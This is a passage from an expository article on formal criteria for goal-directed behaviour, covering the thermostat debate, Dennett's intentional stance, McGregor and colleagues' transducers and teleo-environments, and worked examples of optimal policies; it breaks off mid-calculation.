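# Formal criteria for goal-directed behaviour in stochastic input-output systems

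## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that a system produces in pursuit of some outcome. People attribute it to each other, to animals and often to machines, as when someone says that a thermostat is trying to warm the room. Philosophers, biologists, engineers and computer scientists have proposed criteria for when such a description is correct, and some have stated theirs mathematically. The mathematical work mostly concerns systems that receive inputs and produce outputs in discrete time steps, and whose behaviour is partly random.

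A thermostat is the usual simple case. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use one that keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C by switching the heating on when the room cools. A full description of this mechanism doesn't establish whether keeping the room in that range is the thermostat's *goal*. Virgo and colleagues think no physical fact could, because physical facts concern what does happen rather than what should. On their view, the goal comes from an observer who has decided to treat the device as an agent. If the observer designed the device, the goal is part of the specification. A biologist looking at an organism might instead base the goal on a guess about the organism's evolutionary history.

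The opposite case is a machine whose insides and purpose are both unknown. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else built, for reasons the theorist may not know. The theorist knows how the robot responds to whatever reaches its sensors, and wants to find every goal, if any, that its actions are consistent with trying to achieve. One explanation of the robot's behaviour posits a mechanism of gears and control circuits. Another posits beliefs about its surroundings and a goal, such as getting an apple. McGregor and colleagues insist that both explain the same behaviour, so the theorist doesn't have to choose between them.

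Whether such a description is true and whether it is useful are separate questions. "The thermostat wants the room warm" might be true even if an engineer learns nothing new from it. Saying that the robot wants an apple might be the only practical way to predict where it goes next, but a sceptic could accept the predictions and still deny that the robot wants anything.

### The dispute over thermostats

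The modern argument goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The paper became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms.

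Rosenblueth and colleagues considered an object's outputs and how these relate to its inputs, but not its internal organisation. They called active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock doesn't, although people build clocks for a purpose, because its orderly movement isn't directed to a final condition. A roulette wheel doesn't meet it either, since its makers wanted it to be purposeless.

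Within purposeful behaviour they marked out a narrower class, which they called teleological. Negative feedback controls this behaviour: the object's distance from the goal at each moment determines what it does next, so signals from the goal restrain any output that would overshoot. The torpedo's behaviour is teleological because it keeps correcting its course, but a snake's strike at a frog is not, because it is over before any signal from the frog could change it. This definition let the three use the word "teleology" without its traditional implication of a cause that comes later than its effect.

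The feedback half of the proposal is precise, but it depends on the vaguer half, because an error is a distance from a goal and someone has to specify that goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the notion of purpose because of voluntary action. A person who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth and doesn't command particular muscles. They considered this a physiological fact about people, not a matter of interpretation. That may well be right about people, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a torpedo has a purpose.

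The 1943 paper doesn't mention thermostats, but later writers put them in the same category as torpedoes. McGregor and colleagues name Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is a standard textbook, among those who count even simple feedback systems as agents. They also name Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, which is a slight simplification. Even the "weak" notion of an agent in Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), *Intelligent Agents*, requires four properties: an agent runs without direct intervention, responds to its environment, takes the initiative, and communicates with other agents in some shared language. An ordinary thermostat doesn't communicate with other agents. Later lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), *COMP310 Chapter 2*, do list the thermostat as an agent, with the delegated goal of maintaining room temperature,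 but class it as "uninteresting" because its decisions are trivial. *Why people are atypical agents*, a philosophy paper, goes furthest, taking insects and other simple feedback-governed systems as the model cases of agency. On this view, people count as agents only by extension, much as countries and corporations do.

McGregor and colleagues place two philosophers on the other side: Hans Jonas, in a 1953 critique of cybernetics, and Fred Dretske, in a 1999 paper. They read both as conceding that a thermostat may behave in some ways like an agent, but denying that it is one. Dretske's reason is that purposeful action requires thought that controls the behaviour. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes his slogan, "The thinking must explain the doing." Dretske's example is a plant that changes colour. Botanists say it does so to attract pollinators, but he objects that it would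 change colour whether or not any pollinators came.

That objection is weaker against a thermostat, which does respond to whether the room has warmed up. The demand for thought excludes the thermostat instead. Bauer notes that Dretske accepted natural purposes elsewhere, when discussing the function of representations.

### As-if agency

The people in this dispute agree about what a thermostat does, but after decades of argument they still disagree about what else a thing must have to be called an agent. In papers from 2016 and 2017, Simon McGregor instead asked what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent. He left open whether a true agent must meet further conditions.

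His 2017 definition, which McGregor and colleagues quote, involves a system X, a formal theory of rationality R, and a set of cognitive parameters C, which supply the details about the particular agent that R requires. X is an as-if agent with respect to (R, C) if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that R recommends given C. For the thermostat, R could be the rule "take the action most likely to bring about the goal", and C could consist of the goal of a room between 19 °C and 25 °C and the belief that heating warms rooms. When the temperature reading is too low, R recommends heating and the thermostat heats, so it is an as-if agent with respect to that pair. It may also be one with respect to other pairs.

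Someone who doubts that thermostats are agents can still accept all of this. McGregor and colleagues argue that the exercise is worthwhile even if such sceptics are right, because a theory of agency should still explain in what sense a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent. They see a similarity between the old dispute about thermostats and current disputes over whether large language models are agents.

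As-if descriptions are easy to produce, which is a drawback of this approach. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current exactly when it believes we want it to. The description is coherent and fits everything the switch does, but most adults would find it absurd. It therefore matters how much an as-if criterion rules out, and whether it can be used to identify which of the permitted descriptions are silly.

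### Ideas from probability and control

The formal criteria use a few standard concepts. A *stochastic process with inputs and outputs* is a system that takes an input and gives an output at each time step. Chance affects the output, and the probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far but not on future inputs. For example, a thermostat with a worn switch might turn the heating on after only nine in ten cold readings.

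*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. For events A and B, where B has some chance of happening,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If 40 of every 100 readings are cold, and the heating comes on after 36 of those, the probability of heating given a cold reading is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. The same operation applies to a system's whole future behaviour. Suppose the worn switch, once it sticks, tends to stay stuck. Then, given that it has just failed, it is less likely to work next time and the time after that. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use this kind of conditioning throughout *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the technical companion to their first paper.

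*Bayesian filtering* is a way of keeping track of something hidden that changes over time. One holds a probability for each of its possible present values, revises these with every new observation, and carries the result forward to the next step. Take a heating controller that can't see whether a window is open and starts out giving this a probability of 0.2. The temperature then drops. If a drop has probability 0.9 with the window open and 0.3 with it closed, Bayes' rule gives

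P(open | drop) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

Now suppose that before the next reading somebody shuts an open window half the time, and nobody opens a closed one. The controller starts the next step with a probability of about 0.21 that the window is open and repeats the procedure. It doesn't need to remember where the window was earlier, because the current probabilities already include all the useful information from the old readings. An ordinary thermostat stores no such probability, but an observer may still be able to *attribute* beliefs to it that change in this way. Much of the formal work is about when that is possible.

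A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, adds actions and rewards. The world is in some state, the decision-maker acts, and the state changes with odds that depend only on the present state and the action, which is what "Markov" means. The decision-maker never sees the state itself and gets only an observation that carries some information about it, along with a reward that depends on how things are going. A robot feeling its way through dark rooms towards an apple faces a POMDP: it can sense the wall it has bumped into but not where it is, and the reward comes when it touches the apple. In the usual version the task is to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions on the basis of past observations and actions, that makes the expected value of

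r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

McGregor and colleagues change this setup in two ways. They replace the stream of rewards with a single kind of event, success, and the policy should maximise the probability that success happens at least once. They also reverse the engineer's task of finding a good policy for a given POMDP. Their theorist starts with the policy, in the form of the robot's behaviour, and asks which problems it would be the best solution to.

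### Dennett's three stances

The philosophical side of the project comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises them from Dennett's essay "True Believers". Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts from a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, as one would for a rock sliding down a slope. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will do what its designers meant it to do, as nearly everyone does with a working computer.

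Under the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants given those beliefs. jbkjr applies all three stances to a housekeeping robot. Its gears matter for the physical stance, its processor and memory or its user interface for the design stance, and its beliefs and desires for the intentional stance.

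McGregor and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that a stance is something an observer may adopt or drop, though they don't offer their mathematics as a complete formalisation of his view. Some readers of Dennett think that the stance leaves something out. In a comment on jbkjr's post, Chris Leong gives the example of a metal ball that a magnet moves around. From outside, the ball may look like an agent, yet nothing inside it models or pursues anything.

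How much weight to give to the inside of a system, or to its past, is where the main proposals part ways. There are four kinds of criterion:

- Optimal behaviour: an observer may ascribe a goal to a system if its outward behaviour gives the best possible chance of success in some environment, real or imagined.
- Internal states: the observer must be able to read the system's inner states as beliefs, and those beliefs must change as they should when new input arrives.
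- Predictive usefulness: a system has goals to the extent that describing it in terms of goals helps someone predict it.
- History: a system's goal is whatever selection or optimisation shaped it to bring about, even if it now fails to do so.

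## Describing a system by its input-output behaviour alone

To ask whether a robot's behaviour is the best way of getting an apple, a theorist first needs a description of what the robot would do in any circumstances, leaving out how it does it. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of description a *transducer*. Control theorists already work with much the same thing under the name "controlled stochastic process", but McGregor and colleagues chose a new name to emphasise how the description changes as the system runs.

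### The definition

Fix a finite set I of possible inputs and a finite set O of possible outputs. A transducer π is a pair (p, t):

- p is a probability distribution over O, which gives the chance of each possible next output.
- t is a function that takes an input i and an output o and returns another transducer. It only has to cover outputs to which p gives a positive probability.

The system gives an output and then receives an input. If the output was o and the input was i, the transducer t(i, o) describes the system from then on. t(i, o) need not be defined when o has probability zero, because the system's behaviour doesn't determine what it would do after an output it never gives.

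The thermostat with the worn switch turns the heating on after only nine in ten cold readings. Two transducers describe it. The first, C, gives "on" with probability 0.9 and "off" with probability 0.1. The second, W, always gives "off". Either one becomes C after a cold reading and W after a warm reading. This describes the thermostat's behaviour completely, without any reference to springs or wiring.

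The definition looks circular because it defines a transducer in terms of other transducers. Many definitions do this, but they usually have a starting point. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or one more than another natural number, so counting down always reaches 0. The definition of a transducer has no such starting point, because the system never stops.

*Coinduction*, the counterpart of induction for objects that go on forever, makes this legitimate. An inductive definition builds objects up from a base case. A coinductive definition states what one step into an object reveals and requires the remainder to be an object of the same kind. For example, every branch of an infinite tree with no leaves leads to another such tree. A transducer is a tree with a probability distribution at each fork and a branch for each pair of input and possible output. C and W refer to each other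 endlessly, but one can still calculate the probability of any finite run of outputs from them.

Coinduction also gives a way to prove that two transducers are equal. One checks that they give the same distribution over the next output, then shows that their successors are equal. The second step may assume the result being proved, provided it is applied only to the successors. This is valid because two different transducers must differ after some finite number of steps, and the argument covers every step in turn. McGregor and colleagues say that they could have reached all their results without coinduction, but that it keeps the step-by-step dynamics in view.

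### From single steps to whole sequences

The more traditional description gives probabilities for whole sequences at once. For each number n, it has a function pₙ that takes n inputs and gives a distribution over n + 1 outputs. There is one more output than there are inputs because the first output comes before any input. To get these functions from a transducer, one multiplies the probabilities along a branch of the tree:

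pₙ₊₁(o, rest of outputs ‖ i, rest of inputs) = p(o) × P(rest of outputs ‖ rest of inputs, starting from t(i, o)).

For the thermostat starting as C, the chance of "on" followed by "off" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the reading in between is cold, and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it is warm.

Not every family of functions pₙ describes a possible system. McGregor and colleagues require that adding up the probabilities over the last output gives back the distribution for the shorter sequence:

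Σₒ pₙ₊₁(earlier outputs, o ‖ earlier inputs, i) = pₙ(earlier outputs ‖ earlier inputs).

The last input, i, appears on the left but not on the right. Under this *causality condition*, outputs may depend on past inputs but not on later ones. In the thermostat's case, the probabilities of "on, on" and "on, off" are 0.81 and 0.09 if the last reading is cold, and 0 and 0.9 if it is warm. Both pairs add up to 0.9, so the last reading does not affect the probability that the first output is "on". Without the condition, the functions could describe a thermostat that turns the heating on today because tomorrow will be cold. A transducer given in the step-by-step form satisfies the condition automatically.

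The double bar means that, unlike in ordinary conditional probability, the inputs have no probabilities of their own. The description covers what the thermostat does if the room is cold, but not how often the room is cold. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) likewise notes that a close relative of the transducer isn't a joint distribution over actions and observations. One can always add the missing input probabilities. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) turn such an object into a distribution over whole histories by giving the inputs arbitrary probabilities, such as equal ones. Conditioning on the inputs then gives back the original object.

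*Evolution* is the step from a transducer π to its successor t(i, o). In terms of whole sequences, the successor's probabilities are

pₙ₊₁(o, rest of outputs ‖ i, rest of inputs) / p₀(o).

This applies the conditional probability formula from the previous section to the whole future. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, describes it as fixing the first input and conditioning on the first output. If the thermostat receives a warm reading and outputs "on", the probability that "off" comes next is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, as W requires.

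The two forms are equivalent. Unrolling a transducer into sequences multiplies by p(o), and conditioning divides by the same number, so doing one and then the other leaves the first step unchanged. The coinductive assumption covers all later steps. A theorist who has watched the robot for an hour therefore doesn't need to keep the record of that hour, because the evolved transducer already includes everything in it that bears on what the robot will do next.

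### Mixtures

Suppose the theorist doesn't know which of several transducers describes the system, but can give each one a probability. The *mixture* of transducers π₁, π₂, … with weights α₁, α₂, … is itself a transducer. Its chance of giving output o is the weighted average

P(o) = Σₖ αₖ Pₖ(o),

where Pₖ(o) is the chance that πₖ gives o. After output o and input i, it becomes a new mixture, in which every πₖ has evolved by (i, o) and has the weight

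αₖ Pₖ(o) / Σₗ αₗ Pₗ(o).

This is Bayes' rule, with the old weights as the prior and the new ones as the posterior.

For example, take a system that is, with equal chance, either a device that always outputs 0 or a fair coin that outputs 0 or 1. The chance that the first output is 0 is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If a 0 appears, the probability that the system is the constant device rises to ½ / ¾ = ⅔, and the probability that it is the coin falls to ¼ / ¾ = ⅓. The chance that the next output is also 0 is therefore ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ = ⅚. After two zeros it is 9/10, and after three it is 17/18. A single 1 rules out the constant device, so every later output is 0 or 1 with equal chance.

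The mixture changes even though the constant device and the coin do not. It behaves exactly like a third device that counts the zeros so far and adjusts its odds accordingly until the first 1. A theorist's uncertainty about which unchanging device is present therefore gives the same transducer as a real change in the device's odds. No experiment on the outputs that starts from this state of ignorance can distinguish the two cases.

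### Machines with hidden states

An engineer would normally describe the thermostat by its parts. McGregor and colleagues represent such descriptions, including that of the imagined robot's gears and control circuits, as *stochastic Moore machines*. Such a machine has a set of internal states and a starting distribution ψ over them. Its output rule φ gives the probability of each output in each state, and its transition rule θ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the input. An outside observer generally can't see the state, and even someone who knew the starting state would soon lose track of it, because the transitions are random.

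In a *unifilar machine*, the output is still random, but the current state, input and output together determine the next state. Anyone who knows the starting state can therefore work out each later state from the inputs and outputs.

Every stochastic Moore machine has a unifilar machine that behaves the same way. Its states are probability distributions over the hidden states of the original. When the current distribution is ψ, the chance of output o is

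q(o) = Σ_y φ(o ‖ y) ψ(y),

and after output o and input i the new distribution is

ψ′(y′) = Σ_y θ(y′ ‖ y, i) φ(o ‖ y) ψ(y) / q(o).

If there is a continuum of hidden states, integrals replace the sums.

In this example, a heating switch has a contact that is sometimes clean and sometimes dirty, and every reading is cold, so we can ignore the input. A clean contact turns the heating on with probability 0.9, and a dirty one with probability 0.3. Between steps, the contact changes condition with probability 0.2. At the start, each condition has probability 0.5, so the heating comes on with probability 0.6. If it comes on, the probability that the contact was clean rises to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. Allowing for the possible change, the contact is clean at the next step with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If the heating stays off instead, the same calculation gives 0.275.

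The unifilar machine moves from 0.5 to 0.65 or 0.275, depending only on the output. This is Bayesian filtering, as with the open window in the previous section. One can read the number as the belief of an observer who watches the switch without touching it. Whether one can also read a machine's own states as its beliefs is a separate question for the criteria based on internal states. Converting to a unifilar machine can add many states. Here, two hidden states become a range of numbers between 0 and 1.

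A few numbers are sometimes enough to describe the uncertainty about a hidden state, even when the possible states form a continuum. Virgo gives the example of the Kalman filter, a standard tool in control engineering for tasks such as tracking a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. If the system is linear and the initial uncertainty and all the noise follow bell curves, the updated uncertainty also follows a bell curve, so the filter only has to store and update its centre and spread.

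### What the transducer leaves out

We can convert a unifilar machine to a transducer by taking the probability of each output in the current state, letting the state change, and repeating. The transducer contains only the output probabilities, not the states. McGregor and colleagues point out that many different machines therefore give the same transducer, the simplest case being two machines whose states differ only in their labels.

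Devices with the same transducer can differ in much more than their labels. Someone could replace the metal contact that gets dirty with a small computer that stores the number 0.5, generates "on" or "off" with the odds given by that number, and updates the number with the formula above. The transducer would be the same, even though the computer would be doing Bayesian calculations about a contact that doesn't exist. A transducer therefore can't help settle Chris Leong's objection about the metal ball and the magnet, because it omits the internal workings that Leong thinks are important.

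A transducer describes more than a recording of the system would. A clockwork toy might happen to make the same movements as the robot one afternoon, but a transducer also specifies what each would have done if somebody had moved the apple. This makes the theorist's task demanding. McGregor and colleagues assume that the theorist knows, or at least has a model of, how the system would respond to any number of input sequences over any number of trials.

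### Two neighbouring formalisms

Marcus Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence uses objects called *chronological semimeasures*. Its central figure is AIXI, an idealised agent that learns about an unknown environment and tries to maximise its reward. Wyeth and Hutter use chronological semimeasures for both policies and environments, and McGregor and colleagues likewise use transducers for both. McGregor and colleagues also call the two kinds of object equivalent, which is true only with a qualification. For an environment that gives observations e in response to actions a, a chronological semimeasure must satisfy

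ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ Σ ν(e₁…eₜ₊₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₊₁),

where the sum is over the last observation, eₜ₊₁. A transducer requires equality. Hutter's version lets some probability go missing because the interaction may end, for example if the program that computes the environment never produces another observation. Adding an extra output that means "stopped", and then repeats forever, would close the gap. Hutter's theory also restricts attention to environments that a computer could approximate from below, while the definition of a transducer makes no demand about computability.

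*Computational mechanics* studies the structure of random processes by looking for the smallest machine that predicts them. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extend it to systems with inputs. They treat two histories of inputs and outputs as equivalent if, for every future sequence of inputs, both give the same probabilities for future outputs. Each class of equivalent histories is a *causal state*, and the machine that moves between these states is the *ε-transducer*. This machine is unifilar, meaning that its current state, input and output determine its next state. No equally predictive unifilar machine stores less information about the past.

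One example is a device that copies its input, a 0 or a 1, when it has received an even number of 1s since the last 0, and outputs the opposite when the number is odd. No fixed length of input history is enough to predict its output, because the run of 1s could be arbitrarily long. The device has only two causal states, though, and the last input and output together identify the current one, because the count is odd exactly when both were 1. If the device instead gives a random output when the count is odd, no fixed length of combined input and output history is enough either, but two causal states are still sufficient.

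A causal state is a class of pasts, and a transducer is the future behaviour that those pasts share. McGregor and colleagues therefore describe their transducers as the equivalent of causal states, studied as objects in their own right. They don't look for the smallest machine. *AI in a vat* (2025) shows that merging the states that behave identically in any predictive model of a system always gives the same smallest machine, the ε-transducer, up to relabelling.

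Virgo makes the connection exact by collecting all the transducers, for given sets of inputs and outputs, into one unifilar machine. Each transducer is a state of this machine, and a transducer evolves by moving from one state to the next. Every other unifilar machine maps into it in exactly one way, which sends each state to the behaviour that starts there. This construction works when the sets of inputs and outputs are finite. Virgo shows that it can fail when the inputs are arbitrary real numbers, because the possible behaviours no longer form a space on which probability theory works in the usual way.

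The biggest difference from computational mechanics is that Barnett and Crutchfield assume *stationarity*, meaning that a system's statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and work with infinitely long pasts. This suits a signal that has been running for a long time, but not a fuse. A fuse with an infinite past and some chance of an overload each day has almost certainly blown already, so the description leaves out its working life. The transducer of a new fuse instead starts with the fuse intact.

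If a process is stationary and ergodic, one long run shows all of its typical behaviour, so an observer can estimate its probabilities without restarting it. Without these assumptions, an observer can't rely on one run, however long. For example, if a robot breaks its arm in the first minute, the rest of the run shows only how a robot with a broken arm behaves.

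## Environments with a success signal, and what makes a policy optimal

A transducer describes everything the robot would do, but it doesn't specify a goal. To ask whether the robot behaves as if it wanted an apple, the theorist has to add a world for the robot to act in and a rule for when it has succeeded. McGregor and colleagues combine the world and the rule in a second transducer, which they call a *teleo-environment*.

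### Connecting a policy to an environment

Let A be a finite set of actions and S a finite set of sensor values. The *policy* π is the transducer of the system under study, which takes sensor values as inputs and gives actions as outputs. A *teleo-environment* ε takes actions as inputs and gives, at each step, a sensor value together with either ⊤ ("success") or ⊥ ("nothing"). The part of the output that carries these two symbols is the *telos channel*. The symbol ⊥ means only that success hasn't happened at this step, not that the policy has failed, since success may come later or may have come already.

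The policy receives the sensor value but not the symbol, so a robot that feels around in the dark may touch the apple without ever finding out. To describe a robot that does find out, one can choose an ε that sends a special sensor value with every ⊤, but the definition doesn't require this.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance*, an earlier version of the work, specify that the policy and the environment give their outputs simultaneously and don't take turns. The probability of action a, sensor value s and symbol t at a given step is therefore a simple product:

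P(s, t, a) = P_π(a) × P_ε(s, t).

The policy and the teleo-environment then each take the other's output as input. The policy evolves by (s, a), the teleo-environment evolves by (a, (s, t)), and the next step begins. The coupled pair takes no outside input, so it is an ordinary random process with probabilities defined over whole runs. An action can affect success only from the next step onwards, so the policy has no influence on whether ⊤ appears at step 0.

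### The probability of at least one success

The policy's score is the probability that ⊤ appears at least once. Let rₙ be the probability that it appears for the *first* time at step n. A run has at most one first success, so these probabilities add up without double counting:

V(π, ε) = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …

Vₙ denotes the sum up to step n. Vₙ never decreases as n grows and never exceeds 1, so it has a limit, which is V.

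For example (this one isn't in the papers), suppose an apple is in the left box with probability 0.7 and in the right box with probability 0.3. A robot searches one box at each step. Searching the correct box finds the apple only half the time, and the sensors always report the same thing. ⊤ appears one step after the robot finds the apple. A robot that always searches the left box has r₁ = 0.35, r₂ = 0.175, r₃ = 0.0875 and so on, which add up to 0.7. A robot that alternates between the boxes, starting with the left, has r₁ = 0.35, r₂ = 0.15, r₃ = 0.175, r₄ = 0.075 and so on, which add up to 1.

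McGregor and colleagues also derive a recursion for V. Either success comes now, or it doesn't and the score depends on what follows:

V(π, ε) = Σ P_π(a) [P_ε(s, ⊤) + P_ε(s, ⊥) V(π′, ε′)],

where the sum is over all s and a, π′ is π evolved by (s, a), and ε′ is ε evolved by (a, (s, ⊥)). Take the robot that always searches the left box, just after its first search. Success comes with probability 0.35. If it doesn't come, the probability that the apple is on the left drops to 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.538, which is also the robot's remaining chance of ever finding it. The recursion gives 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.538 = 0.7, as it should.

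McGregor and colleagues warn that the recursion can't serve as the definition of V, even though the definition of a transducer also refers to its own successors, because the constant 1 satisfies the equation too. In the example, setting the remaining chance to 1 gives 0.35 + 0.65 × 1 = 1, which is consistent with the recursion but wrong. The problem is worst in what they call the *doom environment*, where ⊤ never appears whatever the policy does. There the recursion only requires today's score to equal tomorrow's, so any constant satisfies it.

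A transducer gives a distribution over outputs at every step, whereas a score of 1 can satisfy the recursion even if success never arrives, because each step can defer success to a later one. The sum over first successes rules this out because it includes only success at a definite step. V is still the smallest non-negative solution of the recursion. Any such solution is at least V₀, so by the recursion it is at least V₁, then at least V₂, and so on, which makes it at least V.

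V has another useful property, which McGregor and colleagues prove for mixtures of finitely or countably many transducers. If the policy is a mixture of policies πₖ with weights αₖ, and the environment is a mixture of environments εₗ with weights βₗ, then

V = Σₖ Σₗ αₖ βₗ V(πₖ, εₗ).

The two-box example is a mixture of this kind. Always searching the left box succeeds with probability 1 if the apple is there and 0 if it isn't, so the overall probability of success is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. ε can therefore represent both uncertainty about which world the robot is in and chance events within a world.

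### Why "at least once"

Unlike the usual POMDP criterion, V does not increase if a policy succeeds sooner or more than once. In the example with the boxes, alternating scores 1 whichever box the robot starts with. With a reward of 1 for finding the apple, discounted by γ = 0.9 per step, starting with the left box would instead score about 0.73 and starting with the right about 0.70.

Probabilities of success also combine differently from rewards. Three independent attempts that each succeed half the time yield 1.5 successes on average, but the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. McGregor and colleagues therefore expect a version with discounted rewards to behave somewhat differently, but they do not pursue it. In the 2024 version, they call their criterion "arguably more intuitive" and arguably simpler mathematically.

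The philosophical motivation cited for teleo-environments is a heuristic argument in *The physical mandate for belief-goal psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) that one can legitimately predict some events from assumptions about later ones. This resembles Aristotle's final cause. For example, if one assumes that a traveller will be on the nine o'clock train, one can predict that she will leave home before nine. But she might have misread the timetable, so McGregor and Chrisley hold that such explanations need something resembling fallible beliefs. A teleo-environment supplies both an event that the traveller is trying to bring about and a possibly mistaken picture of the world.

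The choice between the two criteria matters less than it seems, because success probability can imitate discounting. Take any task with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ. Construct a teleo-environment that sends the same sensor values but also, without the policy's knowledge, closes the contest with probability 1 − γ at each step. At the step when it closes, ⊤ appears with a probability equal to the current reward, and it never appears afterwards. The probability of success at step n is γⁿ(1 − γ) times the expected reward at that step, so

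V = (1 − γ) × (expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are now the rewards. Both criteria then rank all policies in the same order. (This construction treats discounting as a chance that everything stops, which is a familiar reading of it, but it isn't in McGregor and colleagues' papers.)

The same trick helps with the thermostat. Keeping a room between 19 °C and 25 °C isn't an event that happens at some step, so "success at least once" doesn't obviously cover it. One can let the contest close at a random time and count it as a success if the room has stayed in range until then. McGregor and colleagues suggest the more direct route of minimising the probability of failure. They expect this to give similar results but don't work it out.

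### Beliefs and goals in a single object

Suppose the robot may open only one of the two boxes, and that success has probability 0.7 if it opens the left one and 0.3 if it opens the right one. The theorist could say that the robot wants the apple and is 70% confident that it is on the left. Alternatively, the theorist could say that the robot is certain that there is an apple on the left and a pear on the right, but that its goal counts an apple as success with probability 0.7 and a pear with probability 0.3. The second description is odd, but if the robot's sensors can't distinguish apples from pears, it corresponds to exactly the same ε, so we can't tell from ε how much of the 0.7 is belief and how much is desire.

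McGregor and colleagues accept this. They say that a teleo-environment embodies a goal and an environment in a way that "can't easily be separated", so changing the goal also changes the environment. They contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, usually taking the environment as known. Their theorist can't take the environment as known. An observer can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour only by knowing its beliefs, and vice versa. They cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman for a similar argument about choices in economics.

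The theorist can separate out part of the belief by ignoring the telos channel, which reduces ε to a prediction of sensor values given actions. Two teleo-environments can share this prediction but differ in their predictions of success. However, this method covers only beliefs that make a difference to what the robot senses. The robot with the boxes has no such beliefs about the apple, so almost none of its belief can be separated out this way.

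### Optimal policies

A policy π is *optimal* for ε if no policy does better:

V(π′, ε) ≤ V(π, ε) for every policy π′.

One can also restrict the comparison to a class T of policies, such as those with little memory, so that both π and the alternatives π′ must belong to T. If π is optimal for ε, McGregor and colleagues regard ε as a *permissible* attribution, meaning that an observer may consistently treat the system as an ideally rational agent with the beliefs and goal that ε encodes. They don't require ε to resemble the system's actual environment, so an observer may permissibly treat a robot in an empty room as believing that there is an apple behind the door.

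Even a random policy can be optimal. Any policy that keeps going back to both boxes forever scores 1, including one that tosses a coin at every step to decide where to look. In the doom environment every policy scores 0, so every policy is optimal. McGregor and colleagues also define a "despair environment", which gives ⊤ with probability ½ at step 0 and then turns into the doom environment. Every policy scores ½ there, so every policy is again optimal.

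Every transducer is therefore optimal for some teleo-environment. This includes a rock, a broken thermostat and a roulette wheel, because an observer can always interpret the system as believing that its actions do not affect success. To rule anything out, the criterion must depend on which teleo-environments a policy is optimal for, or include a stronger requirement, such as that the policy be the only optimal one.

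### When no policy is optimal

Some teleo-environments have no optimal policy. McGregor and colleagues don't discuss such cases, and the following example is not theirs.

A robot watches over an apple that is slowly ripening. It can't sense whether the apple is ripe, and it can pick it only once. Success means picking a ripe apple. If the robot picks at step n, it succeeds with probability

1 − 1/(n + 2),

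which is ½ at step 0, ⅔ at step 1, ¾ at step 2, and so on. If it waits forever, it never succeeds.

No policy scores 1. Suppose a policy picks at step n with probability qₙ, where the qₙ add up to at most 1 because the policy may never pick. Its score is the sum of qₙ(1 − 1/(n + 2)). Every term with a positive qₙ is smaller than qₙ, so the total is less than 1. But picking late enough gives a score as close to 1 as one likes, so 1 is the least upper bound of the scores. Whatever step the robot has settled on, it would score higher by waiting one step longer, but if it always waits, it never picks and scores 0.

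The example also works in a simple environment. Suppose the apple starts unripe and ripens with probability ½ at each step. The environment then needs only a few hidden states. Picking after n waits succeeds with probability 1 − (½)ⁿ, which increases with n, so there is still no best time to pick.

A robot that waits a thousand steps and then picks succeeds with probability of about 0.999. The criterion still rules out the obvious description of this robot, that it wants a ripe apple and knows roughly how apples ripen, because no policy is optimal for that ε. A theorist can recover the description by restricting the class of policies, since this robot is optimal among those that must pick by step 1,000. The theorist could also accept policies that come within a small margin of the upper bound, but then somebody has to choose the margin.

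### Whether randomness ever helps

McGregor and colleagues state, in Theorem 6.4.4, that randomness is never needed: for every policy π and every ε, there is a deterministic policy π′ with V(π′, ε) ≥ V(π, ε). The first ripening apple is a good test. Consider a robot that tosses a fair coin at every step and picks the apple at the first heads. It picks at step n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so its score is

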